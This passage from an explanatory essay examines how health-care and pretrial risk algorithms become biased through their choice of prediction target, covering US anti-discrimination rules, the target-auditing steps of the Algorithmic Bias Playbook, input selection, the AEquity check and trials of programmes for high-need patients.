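The duty to identify tools therefore depends on their inputs, while the fault in this case was in the target. A hospital would have had to identify this algorithm because it used age and sex. The duty to reduce risk, in the wording reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), covers discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", which arguably includes racial bias even if the inputs included age and sex but not race. Neither duty would cover a similar tool that also left out age and sex, although the general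 ban would still apply.

These provisions still appear to be in force in December 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. Those parts did not include the section on decision tools, and the rest of the rule remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it had ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues found no such intention, so HHS would have little basis for a Title VI case against a hospital that used this algorithm. Patients could not sue over its disparate impact themselves, because the Supreme Court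 ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot bring such claims under Title VI.

The July change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes, so the text of the Section 1557 rule has not changed. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts Section 1557 among the laws that follow a disparate-impact model, which would allow HHS to act on unintended bias. HHS may not do so now, because the executive order of April 2025 requires agencies to abandon this approach wherever they can.

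Hospitals will probably have to do most of the checking for now. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that looser federal requirements for developers will force health systems to build their own procedures for vetting clinical AI. A hospital can repeat the central test of the 2019 audit without seeing the model's code if it has its patients' scores, self-reported race and later health records.

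## Choosing and testing what the system predicts

The 2019 audit found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health instead of the costs it predicted. Some of the same researchers later turned this comparison into a general procedure. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, distinguish an algorithm's actual target, the variable it predicts, from its ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know. In outline, an organisation should:

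1. List every algorithm it uses, including simple point scores.
2. Name the decision that each one informs, and the ideal target for that decision.
3. Find out exactly which variable the algorithm predicts.
4. List what could make the two targets diverge, and for whom.
5. Test whether people with the same score have the same level of the ideal target in every group.
6. If they don't, change the target, collect better data or stop using the algorithm.

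Finding the actual target can take some work. In the playbook's main example, a manager calls a tool a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, says "risk". The actual variable, next year's medical costs, appears only in the developer's promotional material. The manager does explain that the tool is used to decide whom to enrol in a programme of extra care, so the ideal target is the need for care that extra help could meet.

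These are four more of the playbook's examples from health care:

| What the algorithm informs | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap may differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets preventive care | New onset of a disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
| How a clinic schedules appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
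| Where a patient goes after hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | The same loss of mobility affects poorer people more |
| How severe knee arthritis is | Actual severity | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

The last column matters most. If costs were a noisy measure of need, but equally noisy for everybody, predicting them would waste some places in the programme but would not put any group at a disadvantage.

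The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). A prison system had set a minimum height and weight for its staff because the job required strength. The Court ruled against the requirement, which excluded many women. The prison system could have tested applicants' strength directly.

### Testing, replacing and combining targets

In step 5, the analyst tests whether the scores are calibrated across groups, using the ideal target as the outcome. If the organisation acts only on scores above a threshold, the analyst also compares the groups' average outcomes above it. Nobody records "need" directly, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with several measures of it, as the 2019 audit did with chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results.

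The decision also affects which errors matter. Places in a care programme are scarce, so enrolling someone who doesn't need one takes it from someone who does. A quick first assessment in an emergency department uses few resources, but missing a critical illness can be fatal. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that ranked emergency patients using a nurse's judgement and a prediction of how many resources each patient would use. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team found that the ranking caught these much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

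If an algorithm fails, the first remedy to try is retraining it on the measure that exposed the fault. In the 2019 study, that change nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Developers can also combine several measures in an index, as the algorithm's manufacturer did with health and cost. This helps only if the measures have different faults. Costs, diagnoses and blood tests all miss a person who never sees a doctor, so averaging the three would miss that person too.

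If no available measure is good enough, the remaining choices are to collect new data or suspend the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, in their work with dozens of organisations, algorithms had the wrong target far more often than they predicted a good target badly. This experience is not a representative survey, but it is a good reason to check the target before spending months on the inputs.

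### Arrest as a substitute for crime

Judges in the United States often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. They want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but developers train the scores on later arrests or convictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and arrested a larger share of the Black people delivering drugs than of the white people doing so.

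A hospital can use health records instead of cost as the prediction target, but courts have no records of undetected crime. Developers who must use arrests as the target can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that including every available input, as is usually advised, can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Their rule is to drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the recorded target and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

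An invented example shows how the signs can differ. Two people each have four past arrests, but one lives where police are twice as likely to make an arrest for any given offence. Each person's offending moves three quarters of the way back towards an average of four offences a year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 50% | 25% |
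| Past offences implied by the arrests | 8 | 16 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The person in the heavily policed area will probably commit fewer offences but be arrested more often. A model that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and past arrests therefore ranks the two people in the wrong order. Removing neighbourhood gives them the same score, which is still imperfect but does less harm. A developer who could observe offending would keep neighbourhood, because the model would learn that the same arrest record indicates less offending in a heavily policed area.

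The proof compares the mean squared error on the true outcome with and without the extra input:

added error = V − 2C

V is how much the extra input makes predictions vary among people who are otherwise alike. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people. V is positive whenever the input changes any predictions, so the error must rise if C is zero or negative. If half the people in the example live in each area, V is 0.14 and C is −0.375, so including neighbourhood adds 0.89 to the error.

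The formula also shows that an extra input always adds error when the signs are opposite, and that it adds error even when the signs match if C is less than half of V. The sign-based rule assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the extra input. The usual advice still holds if the recorded target differs from the truth only by random, independent error.

But applying the rule requires knowing something about the true outcome, which the developer lacks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending, so they tried a range of assumptions about how it related to neighbourhood. Leaving neighbourhood out gave better predictions if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, while including it was better if they offended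 sufficiently more. The study therefore can't settle whether a real court should use neighbourhood, because the answer depends on this difference in offending, which the researchers had to assume. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample where possible, even if the sample is too small to train a model.

### Fewer inputs in the health-cost case

In health care, the true outcome is easier to approximate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic dataset released with the 2019 study to train two models that predicted cost. One used 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the other used only the 128 that described current health.

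They then simulated care programmes of different sizes and counted how many of the enrolled patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every size, the model with 128 inputs enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who gets care, so removing it made the model rely more on illness.

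This somewhat qualifies the advice in the playbook, where Obermeyer and colleagues argue that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Changing the inputs may not remove the bias, but it can evidently reduce it, which is useful to a hospital whose supplier won't change the target. Unlike the reasons discussed earlier for dropping an input, the aim here is to predict the true outcome better, and the input need not reveal anyone's group.

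The result has limits. Synthetic records only approximate real patients. The researchers removed the 22 inputs together because none of them directly described health, and did not test the rule on each one. They also measured high need by counting diagnoses, which is an imperfect measure.

### AEquity, an automated check on targets

Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no basic check can reveal a wrong target, because a person has to state what the right one would be. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a partial way round this. Their measure, AEquity, compares how difficult it is for a model to learn the patterns in two groups' records when both groups have the same label, such as "high cost". It works roughly like this:

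1. Take equal numbers of records from each group and label them using one possible target.
2. For each group, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it.
3. Repeat this with samples of different sizes and record how the rebuilding error changes.
4. Use the curvature of that relationship to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the group's patterns.
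5. Compare the groups' estimates on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as many records.

A large difference suggests that the label covers different kinds of patients in each group. For example, if Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same cost, the high-cost Black and White patients might have quite different records.

Gulamali and colleagues tested this on 1,024 patients from the public version of the 2019 data, half Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the difference between the groups was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) when total cost defined risk, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. The difference was also significant when avoidable cost defined risk. When active chronic conditions defined risk, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference was not distinguishable from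 zero.

The measure thus supported the same target as the 2019 audit, using about 3% of the available records. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which answer to expect. The results were also less clear for low-risk patients, where all three targets produced significant differences, although the smallest was with chronic conditions as the target.

AEquity can't prove that a target is fair, because it measures how hard records are to learn, not how ill people are. If every Black patient had one more condition than a White patient with the same label, but the two sets of records were equally varied, the measure could in principle show no difference. A difference could also arise for a harmless reason, such as a wider range of illnesses in one group. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference unless the data contain it, and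 that fixing a distorted label may require experts to create new labels.

Someone also has to supply the candidate targets. In a national health survey, the researchers compared deaths over different follow-up periods and found the smallest difference between Black and White people at five years (0.60, compared with 1.00 at one year). But a doctor deciding who needs help this winter may have a good reason to predict deaths within a year, and AEquity doesn't account for that. It is more useful for deciding which targets to investigate than for choosing one automatically.

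### Why diagnosis counts are also flawed

The recorded number of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost, but it also depends on access to care. Suppose people in two groups have four conditions each on average, and doctors have diagnosed 90% of the conditions in group A and 70% in group B. The recorded averages would be 3.6 and 2.8. A model that predicted the recorded numbers perfectly would rank group B as healthier.

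Obermeyer and colleagues accept this point. Patients have to turn up to receive a diagnosis or have their blood pressure taken, so the researchers recommend using as many different measures as possible. The problem does not undermine the main finding of the 2019 audit. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health would have been larger than the audit measured. The problem matters more for the replacement model, which could pass a test based on diagnoses while still overlooking people whose illnesses are undiagnosed.

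One of the playbook's partner organisations tried to find such people. It wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to patients with poorly controlled diabetes, which an HbA1c test can detect. The partner trained its model only on people with a test result, rather than using the common method of counting untested people as healthy, and then applied the model to everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to untested people with the highest predicted values. In early results, the model identified a disproportionate number of people of colour and people in poorer areas.

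This approach assumes that medical records relate to blood sugar in the same way for tested and untested people. That may well be wrong, since doctors choose whom to test for a reason. The kits make the method convincing because they check the predictions on the people missing from the original data.

Other targets have the same weakness as cost. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict the use of care, which depends on insurance, local hospitals and willingness to seek help as well as on illness. None of the validation studies they found had compared how well the models worked for Black and White patients. It would help to check, using a question from their checklist, whether the organisation measured the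 target in the same way for every group.

### Trials of programmes for the neediest patients

Even a perfect measure of illness could be the wrong target, because a care programme is meant to help people and the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) separate whether a variable measures a concept well from whether that concept is the right one for the decision.

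Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's chance of going into hospital from 60% to 58%, and another's from 30% to 20%. A model that ranks patients by need would put the first one ahead, but the second would benefit five times as much. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that assuming the neediest benefit most is appealing because it turns the choice of patients into a pure prediction problem.

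The best-known test of a programme for very high users of care took place in Camden, New Jersey. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients with complex medical and social problems to the programme or to usual care. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited the programme group at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The confidence interval ruled out a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points.

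The share of the programme's patients who went into hospital fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but the control group improved by a similar amount. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked very successful. Both groups improved because people chosen at an unusually bad time tend to get better anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a particular problem for algorithms that select people with extreme costs. Finkelstein and colleagues add that many of the most expensive patients won't stay expensive, and that much of the spending on those who do may not be preventable.

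Other trials have had mixed results:

- **Singapore.** *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* describes a trial of 840 patients with repeated hospital stays. Follow-up care did not significantly reduce readmissions, although patients were more satisfied.
- **Memphis.** Powers, Modarai and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Complex Care Management on Spending and Utilization*, found 59% less inpatient care and 37% lower spending in a trial of 253 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.
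- **Boston, 2022.** In *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022), monthly costs rose by $1,933 less per patient in the programme than in the control group. The trial analysed only 131 people, and the differences in emergency visits and admissions were not significant.
- **Boston, 2026.** *Utilization by High-Cost, High-Need Medicaid Patients Receiving Social Worker Care Coordination* (2026) reports a trial of 252 patients selected by a machine-learning algorithm. Relative to the control group, the change in yearly hospital stays since the start of the trial was about 0.4 stays per patient higher among those with a social worker. There was no significant difference in emergency visits or costs.

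The two Boston trials took place in the same health system but chose patients differently. In the earlier one, reviewers read the records of 479 high-risk, high-cost patients and looked for those likely to benefit, and the patients' own doctors then narrowed the list to 166. The researchers think this selection contributed to the earlier trial's better result. But its programme was also more intensive, with home visits and round-the-clock psychiatric crisis care, so comparing the trials can't separate the effect of selection from that of the more intensive care.

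### The case for predicting benefit

These results make it hard to justify choosing patients by need alone. A programme with 100 places does more good if it gives them to people it can help, and a randomised trial provides the data to estimate who they are. An analyst can compare outcomes with and without the programme among similar patients, then train a model to predict the difference.

The Camden data partly support this idea. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) used only facts known before random assignment to predict which patients would take an active part in the programme. Among the 20% most likely to do so, 19% of the programme group returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31% of the control group. The difference in readmissions within 180 days, the original trial's main outcome, was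 not statistically significant. This group had only 156 people, the researchers tried several cut-offs and outcomes, and most of the researchers worked for the organisation that ran the programme. The finding is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as proof that the programme works for some people.

It also shows why selecting on expected benefit could be unfair: a model trained to find the patients most likely to take part would tend to pass over people with the most difficult lives. In the full trial, 9.8% of patients were homeless, 55% were Black and 30% were Hispanic. In the group most likely to take part, 3.8% were homeless, 45% were Black and 53% were Hispanic, and nobody had been arrested in the previous six months.

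Low benefit for homeless patients may result from flaws in the programme. The Camden staff aimed to visit patients within five days of their return home and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28% of them. Unstable housing, the lack of a telephone and a shortage of appointments all got in the way. A model trained on these results would predict little benefit for homeless people. A supporter of predicting benefit could reply that a place in a programme that doesn't help is worth little to a homeless patient. That is true of the programme as it stands, but changing the service might be the better response.

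Predicting benefit also requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measures can be biased. The researchers in the 2026 Boston trial suggest that the extra hospital stays may have been overdue care for patients who had previously gone without. If so, an algorithm that counted fewer hospital stays as success would steer help away from people who had received too little care, much as the cost algorithm did. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The analysis also left out 49 of the 147 patients assigned to a social worker because they never enrolled, which weakens the comparison with the control group.

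The amount of data required is another obstacle. The Camden trial could reliably detect an overall effect of 9.6 percentage points. A difference in benefit between two equal halves of its patients would have to be twice as large, about 19 points, to be detected as reliably. Predicting benefit for individuals would require far more people than any of these trials enrolled.

None of the trials compared selection by need with selection by expected benefit, so the choice between them remains partly moral. Someone who thinks the sickest people have the strongest claim to help may accept a smaller total benefit. A hospital could reasonably use need to decide who is eligible and, if there are more eligible patients than places, choose among them by lottery. Everyone with a similar need would then have the same chance, and comparing those who got a place with those who didn't would show whom the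 programme helps.
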